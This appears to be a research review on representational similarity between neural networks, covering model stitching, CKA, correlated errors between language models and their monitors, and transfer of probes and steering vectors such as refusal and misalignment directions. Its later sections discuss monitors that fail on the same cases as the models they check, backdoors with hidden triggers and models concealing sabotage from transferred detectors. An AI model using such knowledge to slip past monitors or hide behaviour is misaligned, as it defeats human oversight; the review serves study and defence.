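Researchers gave each handwritten digit its own background colour, so either shape or colour was enough to identify it. One network had learned to use only shape and another only colour. They then joined the colour network's early layers to the shape network's later layers and trained the connecting map on the coloured digits. At every layer they tried, the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

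The colour network might have let some information about shape through. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits and used plain coloured images, one colour per class. Once they had fitted the map, a network trained on greyscale digits sorted these colours with 100% accuracy. They then replaced the first network's representations with ten clusters of random numbers, and stitching still worked.

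Results were more mixed in larger networks. When a network trained on ImageNet photographs was joined to one trained to recognise birdsong just before the final classifier, the combined network classified ten classes of photographs with 88% accuracy. The birdsong network scored 78% on its own task. Joining the networks before the first block of layers gave only 15%. Clustered noise reached 100% in an ImageNet network from the fourth block onwards, but less than 5% at the first two blocks.

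This is probably because the connecting map learns from labels. If model A's representation has well-separated clusters, the map only has to send each cluster to a region that model B's later layers label correctly. Smith and colleagues even connected a network to itself so that it labelled every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. When they blurred the noise clusters, accuracy fell.

These results weaken the stitching evidence for the "Anna Karenina scenario", especially at late layers, where little computation remains. Early stitches are more informative in large networks, because they are harder to achieve by matching clusters. A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because training may not have found a good map.

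Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a test that accounts for what each model ignores. For each training image $x$, they start from random noise and adjust it to produce an image $x'$ that model A represents almost exactly as it represents $x$. They then train the map so that the combined network reproduces model B's response to $x'$, and test the combined network on ordinary images. The map works if model B ignores the same differences as model A, because model B then responds to $x'$ as it would to $x$. If model B relies on something that model A ignores, the map learns the wrong responses and the combined network makes errors on the ordinary images.

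This version distinguished between image classifiers that used different cues, which standard stitching had made look similar. It also found less similarity than earlier studies had between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial changes. However, the adjusted images may look nothing like photographs, so a low score could reflect differences on inputs that neither model would receive in practice.

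A theoretical result also supports similarity scores. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that *kernel alignment*, the family of scores that includes CKA, can bound the error of a stitched model on new data. Agreement between representations can therefore guarantee that one is usable in place of the other after a suitable map, but this does not show that the two models already use them in the same way.

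### Sixteen language models and 800 problems

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for the same gap between representation and computation in trained language models. They tested 16 models from eight families, 14 of them with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and the other two with 70 and 72 billion. They used 200 problems from each of four benchmarks, which covered school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and common-sense completion. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of each problem and computed linear CKA for all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

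A problem counted as hard if at most four of the 14 models solved it and easy if at least ten did. Each model's layers were split at a "decision" layer, the first at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly.

| First condition / second condition | CKA, first | CKA, second |
|---|---|---|
| Hard / easy problems, 14 models | 0.897 | 0.830 |
| Hard / easy problems, with the two largest models | 0.901 | 0.839 |
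| Hard / easy problems, four models without instruction tuning | 0.962 | 0.827 |
| Hard / easy problems, mathematics only | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Before / after the decision layer | 0.875 | 0.274 |
| Untrained / trained models | 0.864 | 0.612 |

Usama and Chang conclude that language models share a way of encoding their inputs but not of reasoning about them. They suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over the words of hard problems, which would make their representations less specific to each model. In the six models they checked, attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.48 in magnitude. These correlations don't show that diffuse attention makes the representations more similar.

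They also tested whether models use a particular piece of shared information. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly. When they applied the probe to another model, it was right 66% of the time on average. Removing the directions that the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers in the first test, and 5.5% in a larger one restricted to easy problems. They call the shared information "epiphenomenal", meaning that it is present but has little effect.

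### How well the conclusions hold up

Whether models agree more on problems they fail depends on the subject. They clearly do in science (a gap of 0.110) and common misconceptions (0.084), but the gap is only 0.007 in common-sense completion, and in mathematics they agree less on problems they fail, by 0.122. The unweighted average of the four gaps is about 0.02, much less than the overall gap of 0.067, so the overall gap may partly reflect which subjects supply the hard and easy problems.

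Usama and Chang explain the exception by saying that mathematics allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. Their explanation resembles the contravariance principle, but they proposed it after seeing the result and say it needs independent testing.

The CKA values are also hard to interpret because the study uses uncorrected CKA on small bins, with 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones, while the models have thousands of neurons. If activations were normally distributed with 100 effective dimensions, unrelated representations of the 201 hard problems would score about 0.33.

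The difference in bin size can shift this baseline by at most 0.03, but a difference in effective dimensions could matter more. If the true similarity were 0.70 for both hard and easy problems, but the hard ones had 300 effective dimensions and the easy ones had 200, the measured scores would be about 0.88 and 0.84. Debiased CKA would show how much of the gap is real. Neighbour overlap, which width barely affects, is higher for hard problems (0.645) than for easy ones (0.584), which gives the pattern some support.

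The study's most striking result is the sharp drop in CKA after the decision layer, with a gap of more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. But the paper also reports an average CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the decision. A few large directions found in only one model of each pair could also lower the score, and a removal curve would help check this. Murphy and Brostow found that the output directions they compared agreed more in late layers than in early ones. The two studies measure different things, but together they leave it unclear whether late computation diverges.

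Untrained models also agree more than trained ones by neighbour overlap, 0.592 against 0.435, so small-sample inflation of CKA can't be the whole explanation. The four benchmarks differ in format and length, and even a random network can preserve such differences. Usama and Chang infer that training makes models less similar, and that the remaining agreement comes from shared architecture and data statistics. The first claim fits the figures, but the second doesn't follow from them, because training could replace the original agreement with a different kind. Comparing each trained model with untrained ones, as Kornblith and colleagues did for image networks, would help to separate the two possibilities.

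The evidence about the probe is the weakest. Always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, so the transferred probe gains only about three percentage points. The paper also doesn't explain how a probe with one weight per neuron can run on a model of a different width. The first removal test had only five problems that all 14 models solved. If it covered every model, there were 70 answers, and 1.5% of them is about one changed answer. The larger test used 60 to 100 problems for each of eight models, so its figure of 5.5% is more reliable.

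Even so, a model doesn't obviously need to represent whether it will be right in order to choose an answer. The probe may detect signs that a problem is difficult, and the model could still solve the problem the same way without them. If few answers change when the signal is removed, that suggests this signal has little effect on the answer, but other shared information could still have a large effect.

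The narrower point that high similarity doesn't indicate success still holds. A smaller and more controlled study from 2026, *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, supports it. Its models were two-layer Transformers and two kinds of recurrent network (which read a sequence one item at a time), trained on five artificial tasks such as modular arithmetic and matching brackets. CKA between different architectures stayed moderate even when every model performed near chance. These models can't have shared a working solution, so the similarity must have had another source, such as the structure of the inputs or a common but unhelpful shortcut.

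The same study found that architecture mattered more on some tasks than on others. On a task with nested brackets, a normalised similarity index was 0.90 between the two kinds of recurrent network but 0.55 to 0.68 between either kind and the Transformers. The recurrent networks also performed much better overall, so the difference in performance could explain some of that gap.

### When models make the same mistakes

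Developers increasingly use one language model to grade, train or monitor another, and this works best if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a model makes a harmful error on a share $e$ of tasks, and a monitor's judgement fails on a share $m$. If $\phi$ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure, both happen together on a share

$$P(\text{both fail})=em+\phi\sqrt{e(1-e)\,m(1-m)}$$

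With $e=m=5\%$ and independent failures, an error gets past the monitor on 0.25% of tasks. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 2.6%, ten times as high. The monitor then misses more than half of the model's errors, although its overall failure rate is still 5%.

Two studies from 2025 measured how far language models' errors coincide. Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore propose a score called CAPA, which has the form

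$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

$c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the same chance for independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each 90% accurate on ten-option questions would agree on about 81% of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is about 0.47.

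On this measure, the mistakes of leading language models became more similar as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a simpler measure, the rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Errors were substantially more correlated between accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or base architecture.

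Both measures treat all wrong options alike, which *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges as a limitation. Some wrong answers are closer to being right, so better models may prefer them. Errors can also cluster on harder questions even if the models reason independently. But a monitor that fails on the same cases as the model it checks is a problem whatever the cause.

Goel and colleagues also had nine language models grade 39 others on 8,707 exam questions. The judges marked free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. The correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the graded model's accuracy. For example, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared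 with 67% of a large Llama model's. The Llama model was nevertheless more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, at 51% against 41%.

A judge without an answer key can check answers only against what it has learned, so it will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, even without favouritism in the ordinary sense. Replacing the judge with a different model doesn't solve the problem if the replacement would give the same wrong answers.

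Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, training a strong model on a weaker model's labels also helped more on tasks where the two models' answers differed more. Goel and colleagues attribute this to complementary knowledge, since a weak model that makes the same mistakes as the strong one gives it less new information.

As models become more alike in what they compute, studying one becomes a more useful guide to another. This convergence also has a drawback for safety, because it makes one model less useful as a check on another.

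Representation scores are a poor guide to choosing a monitor, however, because two models with a low CKA could still fail on the same inputs. Goel and colleagues compared outputs, and the stitched and elephant-shaped networks show that representations can constrain outputs only loosely. In Usama and Chang's data, pairs of models had a higher CKA on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than where they agreed (0.906), though CKA values from subsets of different sizes aren't strictly comparable.

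Comparing the models' errors directly is more reliable, and it works even for models that outsiders can only query. The judges in Goel and colleagues' study were open models from 2024 marking exam answers, so developers who want an independent monitor for sabotage or concealed intent would have to test the models they plan to deploy for shared failures on those cases.

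## Do findings about one model hold in another?

The most direct way to test whether a finding about model A holds in model B is to try it there. A researcher builds a tool in model A, such as a probe or a steering vector, and translates it into model B's activations without using any labels from model B. The researcher then compares its effect with the effects of a tool built in model B and of random vectors of the same size. This test should be acceptable both to people who believe in convergence, since their hypothesis predicts success, and to sceptics, since the result doesn't depend on a similarity score.

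### Translating a probe and a steering vector

Translation requires a map between the two models' activations. Researchers run the same prompts through both models and fit a linear map that predicts one model's activations from the other's:

$$h_B\approx Mh_A+b$$

A steering vector $\delta_A$ is a difference between two activations, so the constant $b$ cancels and the carried vector is $M\delta_A$. A probe works the other way round. It computes a score $w^{\top}h_A$ from model A's activations, so using it on model B means estimating $h_A$ from $h_B$. That takes a second map, fitted in reverse, with $h_A\approx Nh_B+c$. Substituting gives

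$$w^{\top}h_A\approx(N^{\top}w)^{\top}h_B+\text{constant}$$

and the carried probe is $N^{\top}w$. The two rules differ for the reason that Yao and colleagues gave: stretching a representation changes probes and steering vectors in opposite ways. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that each kind of tool transfers well only under its own rule.

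### Eleven models and 110 pairs

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested transfer among 11 chat models from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral), with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model can be the source or the target, which gives 110 ordered pairs. For each pair, they fitted a ridge regression, which predicts the target's activations while keeping the map's weights small:

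$$W_\lambda=\arg\min_W\lVert Y-XW\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the centred tables of the source's and target's representations of the same prompts. The penalty $\lambda$ is chosen to give the best predictions on prompts left out of the fit. Each representation is taken from the last token of the prompt, usually at a layer halfway or three-quarters of the way through the model, and is rescaled to length one.

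They carried three tools:

- The *refusal direction* is the average representation of 128 harmful instructions minus that of 128 harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests.
- The *correctness direction* comes from 50 labelled questions. It is the average difference between the representation of the right answer and those of the wrong ones. Armstrong and colleagues used it to pick answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.
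- The *sentiment probe* is the difference between the average representations of 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

They measured success as *recovery*, the share of the effect of the target's own tool that the carried tool reproduces:

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}$$

$E_0$ is the result without any tool. If a model refuses 2% of harmless prompts normally, 72% with its own direction and 37% with one carried over from another model, recovery is $(37-2)/(72-2) = 35/70$, or 50%. The sentiment results are reported as plain accuracy, which averaged 89.5% for the targets' own probes.

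| Prompts used to fit the map | Added refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled prompts of the tool's own kind | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Arithmetic word problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
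| No map: a random direction | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

Negative values mean the tool picked answers less accurately than the model does without it. The random controls rule out the possibility that any push of the same size would have worked. The figures for ordinary questions are quite uncertain, with 95% intervals of 37% to 70% for refusal and −23% to 46% for ARC.

Prompts of the "tool's own kind" are harmful and harmless instructions for refusal, questions followed by candidate answers for correctness, and reviews for sentiment. Refusal requires few added prompts. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless ones, recovery still averaged 102%, and 97% of 500 runs recovered at least 80%. The weakest run recovered 44%. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B was asked to name three jobs related to computer programming. A direction carried over from Qwen2.5-7B through the general map left its answer unchanged,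 but the model refused when the map included the added prompts.

The 102% recovery comes from a single steering strength for each target, so it doesn't mean that carried directions are better than native ones. Over the full range of strengths, recovery was 95% with the added prompts and 67% without them.

### The coverage score

The map fitted on ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the ARC gain, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. This is probably because its prompts contained only questions, while the correctness direction applies to activations from a question followed by an answer.

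Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a number. Let $a_i$ be the tool's component along the $i$-th principal component of the source's activations on the map's prompts, and $s_i$ the sum of the squared positions of those prompts along it. Ridge regression shrinks the tool's component by a factor of $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$, so directions in which the prompts hardly vary nearly disappear. The *coverage score* is the share of the tool's length that survives:

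$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i a_i^2\left(\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}}$$

Suppose $\lambda=1$ and a tool of length one has two components: 0.8 along a direction with $s=9$, and 0.6 along a direction in which the prompts don't vary. The map keeps nine tenths of the first component and none of the second, so $c=0.72$. If we add prompts that raise $s$ to 9 in the second direction too, $c$ rises to 0.90.

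They also prove that coverage limits how far the carried tool can point away from the native one. If the target's activations are a linear function of the source's plus random noise, both on the map's prompts and on the tool's, the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried tool and the expected native tool satisfies

$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1, and it is large when the true relation between the models shrinks the tool more than other directions. Average coverage for refusal was 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with the added prompts. In the best case, $\kappa=1$, the angle is at most about 28 degrees with ordinary questions and 6 degrees with the added prompts. With $\kappa=5$, the limit for the added prompts rises to 30 degrees, and any angle is possible with ordinary questions.

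Across more than 16,000 runs, coverage and recovery tended to rise together. Their rank correlation was about 0.7 for refusal and for both correctness tests, but only 0.45 for the sentiment probe. In the refusal runs, recovery averaged 99% when coverage was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8.

The coverage score is a limited guide because much of the correlation comes from comparing good maps with bad ones. When every pair used the map fitted on ordinary questions, coverage didn't predict which pairs would transfer refusal well (correlation −0.05). There is also no single safe threshold, since that map recovered 77% on TruthfulQA with a coverage of only 0.64.

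In the same experiments, a high similarity score did not guarantee that a map between two models would work outside the domain it was fitted on. In a slightly larger set of 17 chat models, linear CKA at mid depth averaged 0.84, against 0.01 for shuffled inputs. A map fitted on one of nine domains, such as law or arithmetic, had an average $R^2$ of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A negative value means that the map predicts worse than always guessing the domain's average activation. Even a map fitted on eight domains scored −0.62 on the ninth. Similarity scores still helped predict which pairs a map would fit well within a domain, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 between RSA and $R^2$.

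### What the source contributes

The target model didn't require a refusal direction from another model. A direction built in the target itself, from the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, recovered 97%. Choosing prompts because they are harmful or harmless already supplies the labels needed to build a refusal direction, so transferring one saves no work. Armstrong and colleagues take the transferred direction's success as evidence that the mechanism corresponds across models.

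That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. A source with a single neuron that is on for harmful prompts and off for harmless ones would achieve nearly full recovery without sharing any mechanism with the target. A regression of the target's activations on that neuron, with almost no penalty, has a slope equal to the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, which is the target's own refusal direction. Real sources contain far more than one neuron, but the example shows that high recovery after adding the tool's own prompts can come from shared information alone. The 54% from ordinary questions is better evidence that the models' geometry already matched, because most of those questions had nothing to do with refusing.

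For correctness and sentiment, the source provides information that is hard to get from the target's unlabelled activations alone. The researchers looked for a correctness direction in the target without labels by taking the first principal component of the answers to 200 questions. This direction recovered −14% on ARC, compared with 88% for the one carried over from the source, which was about as useful as 25 labelled questions. A sentiment probe carried over with the help of 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built in the target from 10 labelled reviews. These are practical gains, but the researchers never used either tool to steer, and information about correctness can be readable in a model with little influence on its answers.

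### Reading transfers better than steering

Sadeghi and Becker compared probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted maps between the models on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, then used them to transfer the probes and vectors between all six ordered pairs. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing. They compared steering vectors at strengths that had the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral text, so that a vector could not score better just because it was applied more strongly.

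Probes carried from one model to another kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Carried steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. This difference is only a tendency, because nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive under the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance. The target model's own probes were also close to perfect, which makes it hard to see how much worse the carried probes were. On a scale that corrects for this, carried probes kept 65–79%.

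The maps explained 48–70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. This gap could account for part of the loss in steering.

Even within one model, the best probe was not the best steering vector. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had 21–64% of the effect of steering with the difference between class averages. An auditor who has shown that a probe works in another model still has to test whether steering with the probe's direction changes what that model does.

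### Where transfer failed or was hard to see

The earlier successes on small models fit the coverage account. The backdoor and refusal transfers by Oozeer and colleagues used maps trained on each task's own data, according to Armstrong and colleagues, so coverage was probably high from the start. Lee and colleagues built their maps from random tokens instead, and also moved an anti-toxicity vector from GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 XL. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the vector reduced toxicity in GPT-2 XL by the same 20–25%.

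Syed (2026) reported a much less encouraging result in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. Syed trained four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters to write insecure code. Such training can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model also behaves badly on unrelated requests. Syed measured a simpler symptom by counting how many responses to 115 prompts contained code or described insecure programming. To find a model's misalignment direction, Syed subtracted its average activations before the training from its average activations afterward.

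Subtracting a model's own direction removed the symptom from between 21 and 51 responses. Random directions of the same size did almost nothing in three of the models, and the result for the fourth, Gemma, was borderline. Six of the 12 directions carried over from another model also had a clear effect, removing the symptom from between 13 and 46 responses. In all six cases, though, at least one control direction achieved at least half the reduction. The carried directions changed behaviour, but the results don't show that they did so by acting on misalignment.

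The method may explain part of this failure. Random directions barely affected these models in the first test but had large effects in the second. This suggests that the carried directions, and the random controls matched to them, were much longer in the second test, and a large enough push in any direction disrupts a model. Syed also seems to have fitted the maps on the same 115 prompts, far fewer than the models have neurons. Armstrong and colleagues used thousands of prompts and scaled every push to the target model's usual activations, and their random controls had no effect. But misalignment could also be harder to carry between models than refusal, because each model acquired it in a separate round of training. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to repeat Syed's experiment with better maps.

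Carried directions again worked better for reading than for steering. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the carried direction distinguished activations before and after the training with 72–93% accuracy, though some of these figures are very unstable. In the remaining pair, accuracy was 23%. Syed concludes that it is feasible to use a direction from one model to screen another, but not to correct its behaviour.

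Other results are weak or inconsistent:

- *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Agarwal of all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Carried steering vectors had a win rate of 71.0%, against 68.0% for native vectors and 65.7% for a baseline. The advantage over native vectors wasn't statistically significant. With native steering only 2.3 points above the baseline, the test also had little room to show success or failure.
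- Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, carried the activation for a particular question instead of a general direction. Between three decoder models, the usual design for chatbots, the carried activation was closest to the right question out of 20 in 45–50% of cases, where guessing gives 5%. Inserting it while the target wrote text had a detectable effect in only one of the three pairs, and that effect rested on 30 trials. Both pairs that failed had Mistral-7B as the target, although its activations had been as easy to match as the other target's.
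- An informal replication on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters found a maximum debiased CKA of about 0.2 between families and 0.9 between two Llama models. A probe for sports news carried between the Llama models was 97% accurate, close to the target's own 98.6%. Between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same kind of probe reached 71%, a toxicity probe 64%, and a sentiment probe about 50%, which is chance.

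The last result fits poorly with the coverage account. Between Gemma and Qwen, fitting the map on the probe's own texts didn't help, and for sports news it lowered accuracy from 71% to 50%. Armstrong and colleagues included the same two models and found that fitting on such texts generally helped. Coverage alone doesn't explain this difference, though the two studies also used different layers and fitting procedures, and a single pair of models is limited evidence.

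### Safety directions in image generators

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, transferred a safety direction from language models to image and video generators. They computed the direction from 1,000 pairs of prompts, one safe and one unsafe, that describe nearly the same scene, such as a man lying still on a pavement and a bloodied corpse in the same place. They fitted the maps between models on 27,000 harmless texts, mostly captions and encyclopedia sentences. They then gave the generators prompts that tend to produce unsafe images and counted how many of the resulting images automatic detectors flagged as unsafe.

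| Image generator | Unmodified | Random direction | Own direction | Carried from Llama, ridge map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 31% | 28% | 9% | 11% |
| Flux1-Dev | 29% | 30% | 10% | 12% |
| Qwen-Image | 38% | 22% | 16% | 17% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30% | 17% | 9% | 11% |

The carried directions worked nearly as well as the generators' own. On the two Flux models, random directions had little effect, so the effect seems specific to the carried directions. On the other two, a random direction produced a large part of the reduction in unsafe images, though it damaged the images more than the carried direction did. A rotation-based map reduced unsafe images further, to 0.2% on Z-Image-Turbo, but lowered image quality much more.

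This transfer is between more similar models than it appears, because the steering acts on the part of the image generator that processes the prompt, and that part is itself a text model. In Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, it comes from the Qwen family of language models.

More surprisingly, the maps worked even though they were trained without any unsafe prompts. This is consistent with the coverage account, because coverage depends on whether activations vary along the tool's direction, which can happen without unsafe prompts. Ordinary captions mention bodies, injuries and weapons often enough that they may cover much of the difference between a safe scene and a violent one. A team transferring a safety tool to another model may therefore not always need dangerous examples, but it would have to check coverage for each tool.

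### Larger and differently trained models

In the experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, neither model family nor size affected how well refusal transferred when the map included prompts of the tool's own kind. Recovery averaged 102% both within and across families. A direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters recovered 101% in one with 70 billion, and the reverse transfer recovered 96%. The smaller model has about 1.4% as many parameters as the larger one, which is within the range that Upadhyay and colleagues propose for their public analogs. At least for refusal, this result removes the difference in size as an objection to their proposal.

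The size of the source did affect correctness on ARC. The two smallest sources recovered between −25% and 89%, depending on the target, while every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters averaged 86% or more. This makes sense because a small model can't pass on a distinction it doesn't make well itself. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, did no better on ARC with its correctness direction (34% correct) than without it (37%), so a finding that depends on an ability found only in large models has to come from a large model.

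Differences in training had a limited effect. Between base models, which only predict text, and chat models, the TruthfulQA and sentiment tools recovered 93–101%, and the ARC tool recovered 61–92%. Differences in design may matter more. In the study by Cárdenas Piepereit, activations carried into FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads text in both directions, matched the right question no more often than expected by chance.

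The largest model in any of these tests has 72 billion parameters, and Armstrong and colleagues ran their two largest at reduced numerical precision. All the chat models are Transformers trained on large amounts of human text. Developers deliberately train chat models to refuse some requests, often in similar ways, so refusal may transfer unusually well. Systems trained mainly through long reinforcement learning on software or research tasks could develop internal states with no counterpart in an older chat model, and the experiments on chat models provide little evidence about whether they do.

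### Behaviour that no known prompt elicits

In all these tests, researchers knew how to produce the behaviour they wanted to detect or change. They could write harmful requests, collect reviews, or train a model to write insecure code. Oozeer and colleagues removed a backdoor whose trigger they knew. A safety team is more worried about a trigger that nobody has found, or a model that conceals what it is doing.

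The regression formula shows why this matters. The carried tool is $\delta_AW_\lambda$, with the source's tool $\delta_A$ written as a row. Substituting the solution for $W_\lambda$ gives

$$\delta_AW_\lambda=\delta_A(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y=\sum_i\alpha_i\,y_i$$

where $y_i$ is the target's centred activation on the map's $i$-th prompt, and the weights $\alpha_i$ depend only on the source and the penalty. A carried tool is therefore always a weighted sum of activations that the target produced on the map's prompts. If none of those prompts moves the target along some direction, the carried tool has no component along it. The same is true of a probe that goes through a reverse map fitted by ridge regression.

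Suppose researchers build a lie detector in model A from prompts that ask it to lie, then transfer the detector to model B using a map between the two models' representations. Model B has a separate internal signal that appears only when it hides sabotage, and none of the prompts used to build the map trigger that signal. The transferred detector can't pick it up. The detector might still catch the sabotage if hiding it also involves ordinary lying, but a negative result wouldn't rule out that model B is hiding something.

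The coverage score can be close to 1 even if model B contains something that the prompts never activate, because apart from the choice of penalty, the score depends only on model A's activations. The proof about angles doesn't rule this out either. It compares the carried tool with the tool that model B's own activations would yield on the same defining prompts, and that tool can miss the same thing. Carrying a tool can save labelling examples, but someone still has to elicit the behaviour.

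Finding a few triggered prompts could make a large difference. Suppose a hidden trigger shifts the source's activations by 0.3 along a direction in which they don't otherwise vary, and the penalty is 0.1. One triggered prompt among thousands gives $s\approx0.09$, so the map keeps about 47% of a tool's component along that direction. Sixteen such prompts give $s\approx1.4$, and the map keeps about 93%. The refusal experiments also needed only 16 prompts of each kind, and prompts from other datasets worked nearly as well, so the examples may not have to match the real trigger exactly.

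However, behaviours that are only uncommon may also transfer badly. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tested vectors that steer the language of a model's output, transferring them between Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in web text. On the Bulgarian task, the smaller model's own vector was 31% accurate and the transferred one 1%. On the Czech task, the figures were 42% and 2%. Accuracy was this low even though both models belong to the same family and neither language is secret or especially rare. The link with frequency is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that success with refusal or sentiment extends to behaviour that is rare in training data.

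Researchers could test concealed behaviour more directly with a blind experiment. One team would train a hidden behaviour into a target model, as the backdoor studies do, and keep the trigger secret. A second team would apply tools developed on other models to the target, using only its own prompts, and report what it found before learning the trigger. Some targets would need to have no hidden behaviour, so that the second team couldn't succeed by reporting one every time. The experiment would also need a third team that searches the target without the transferred tools, because those tools help an auditor only if they find something a direct search would miss.
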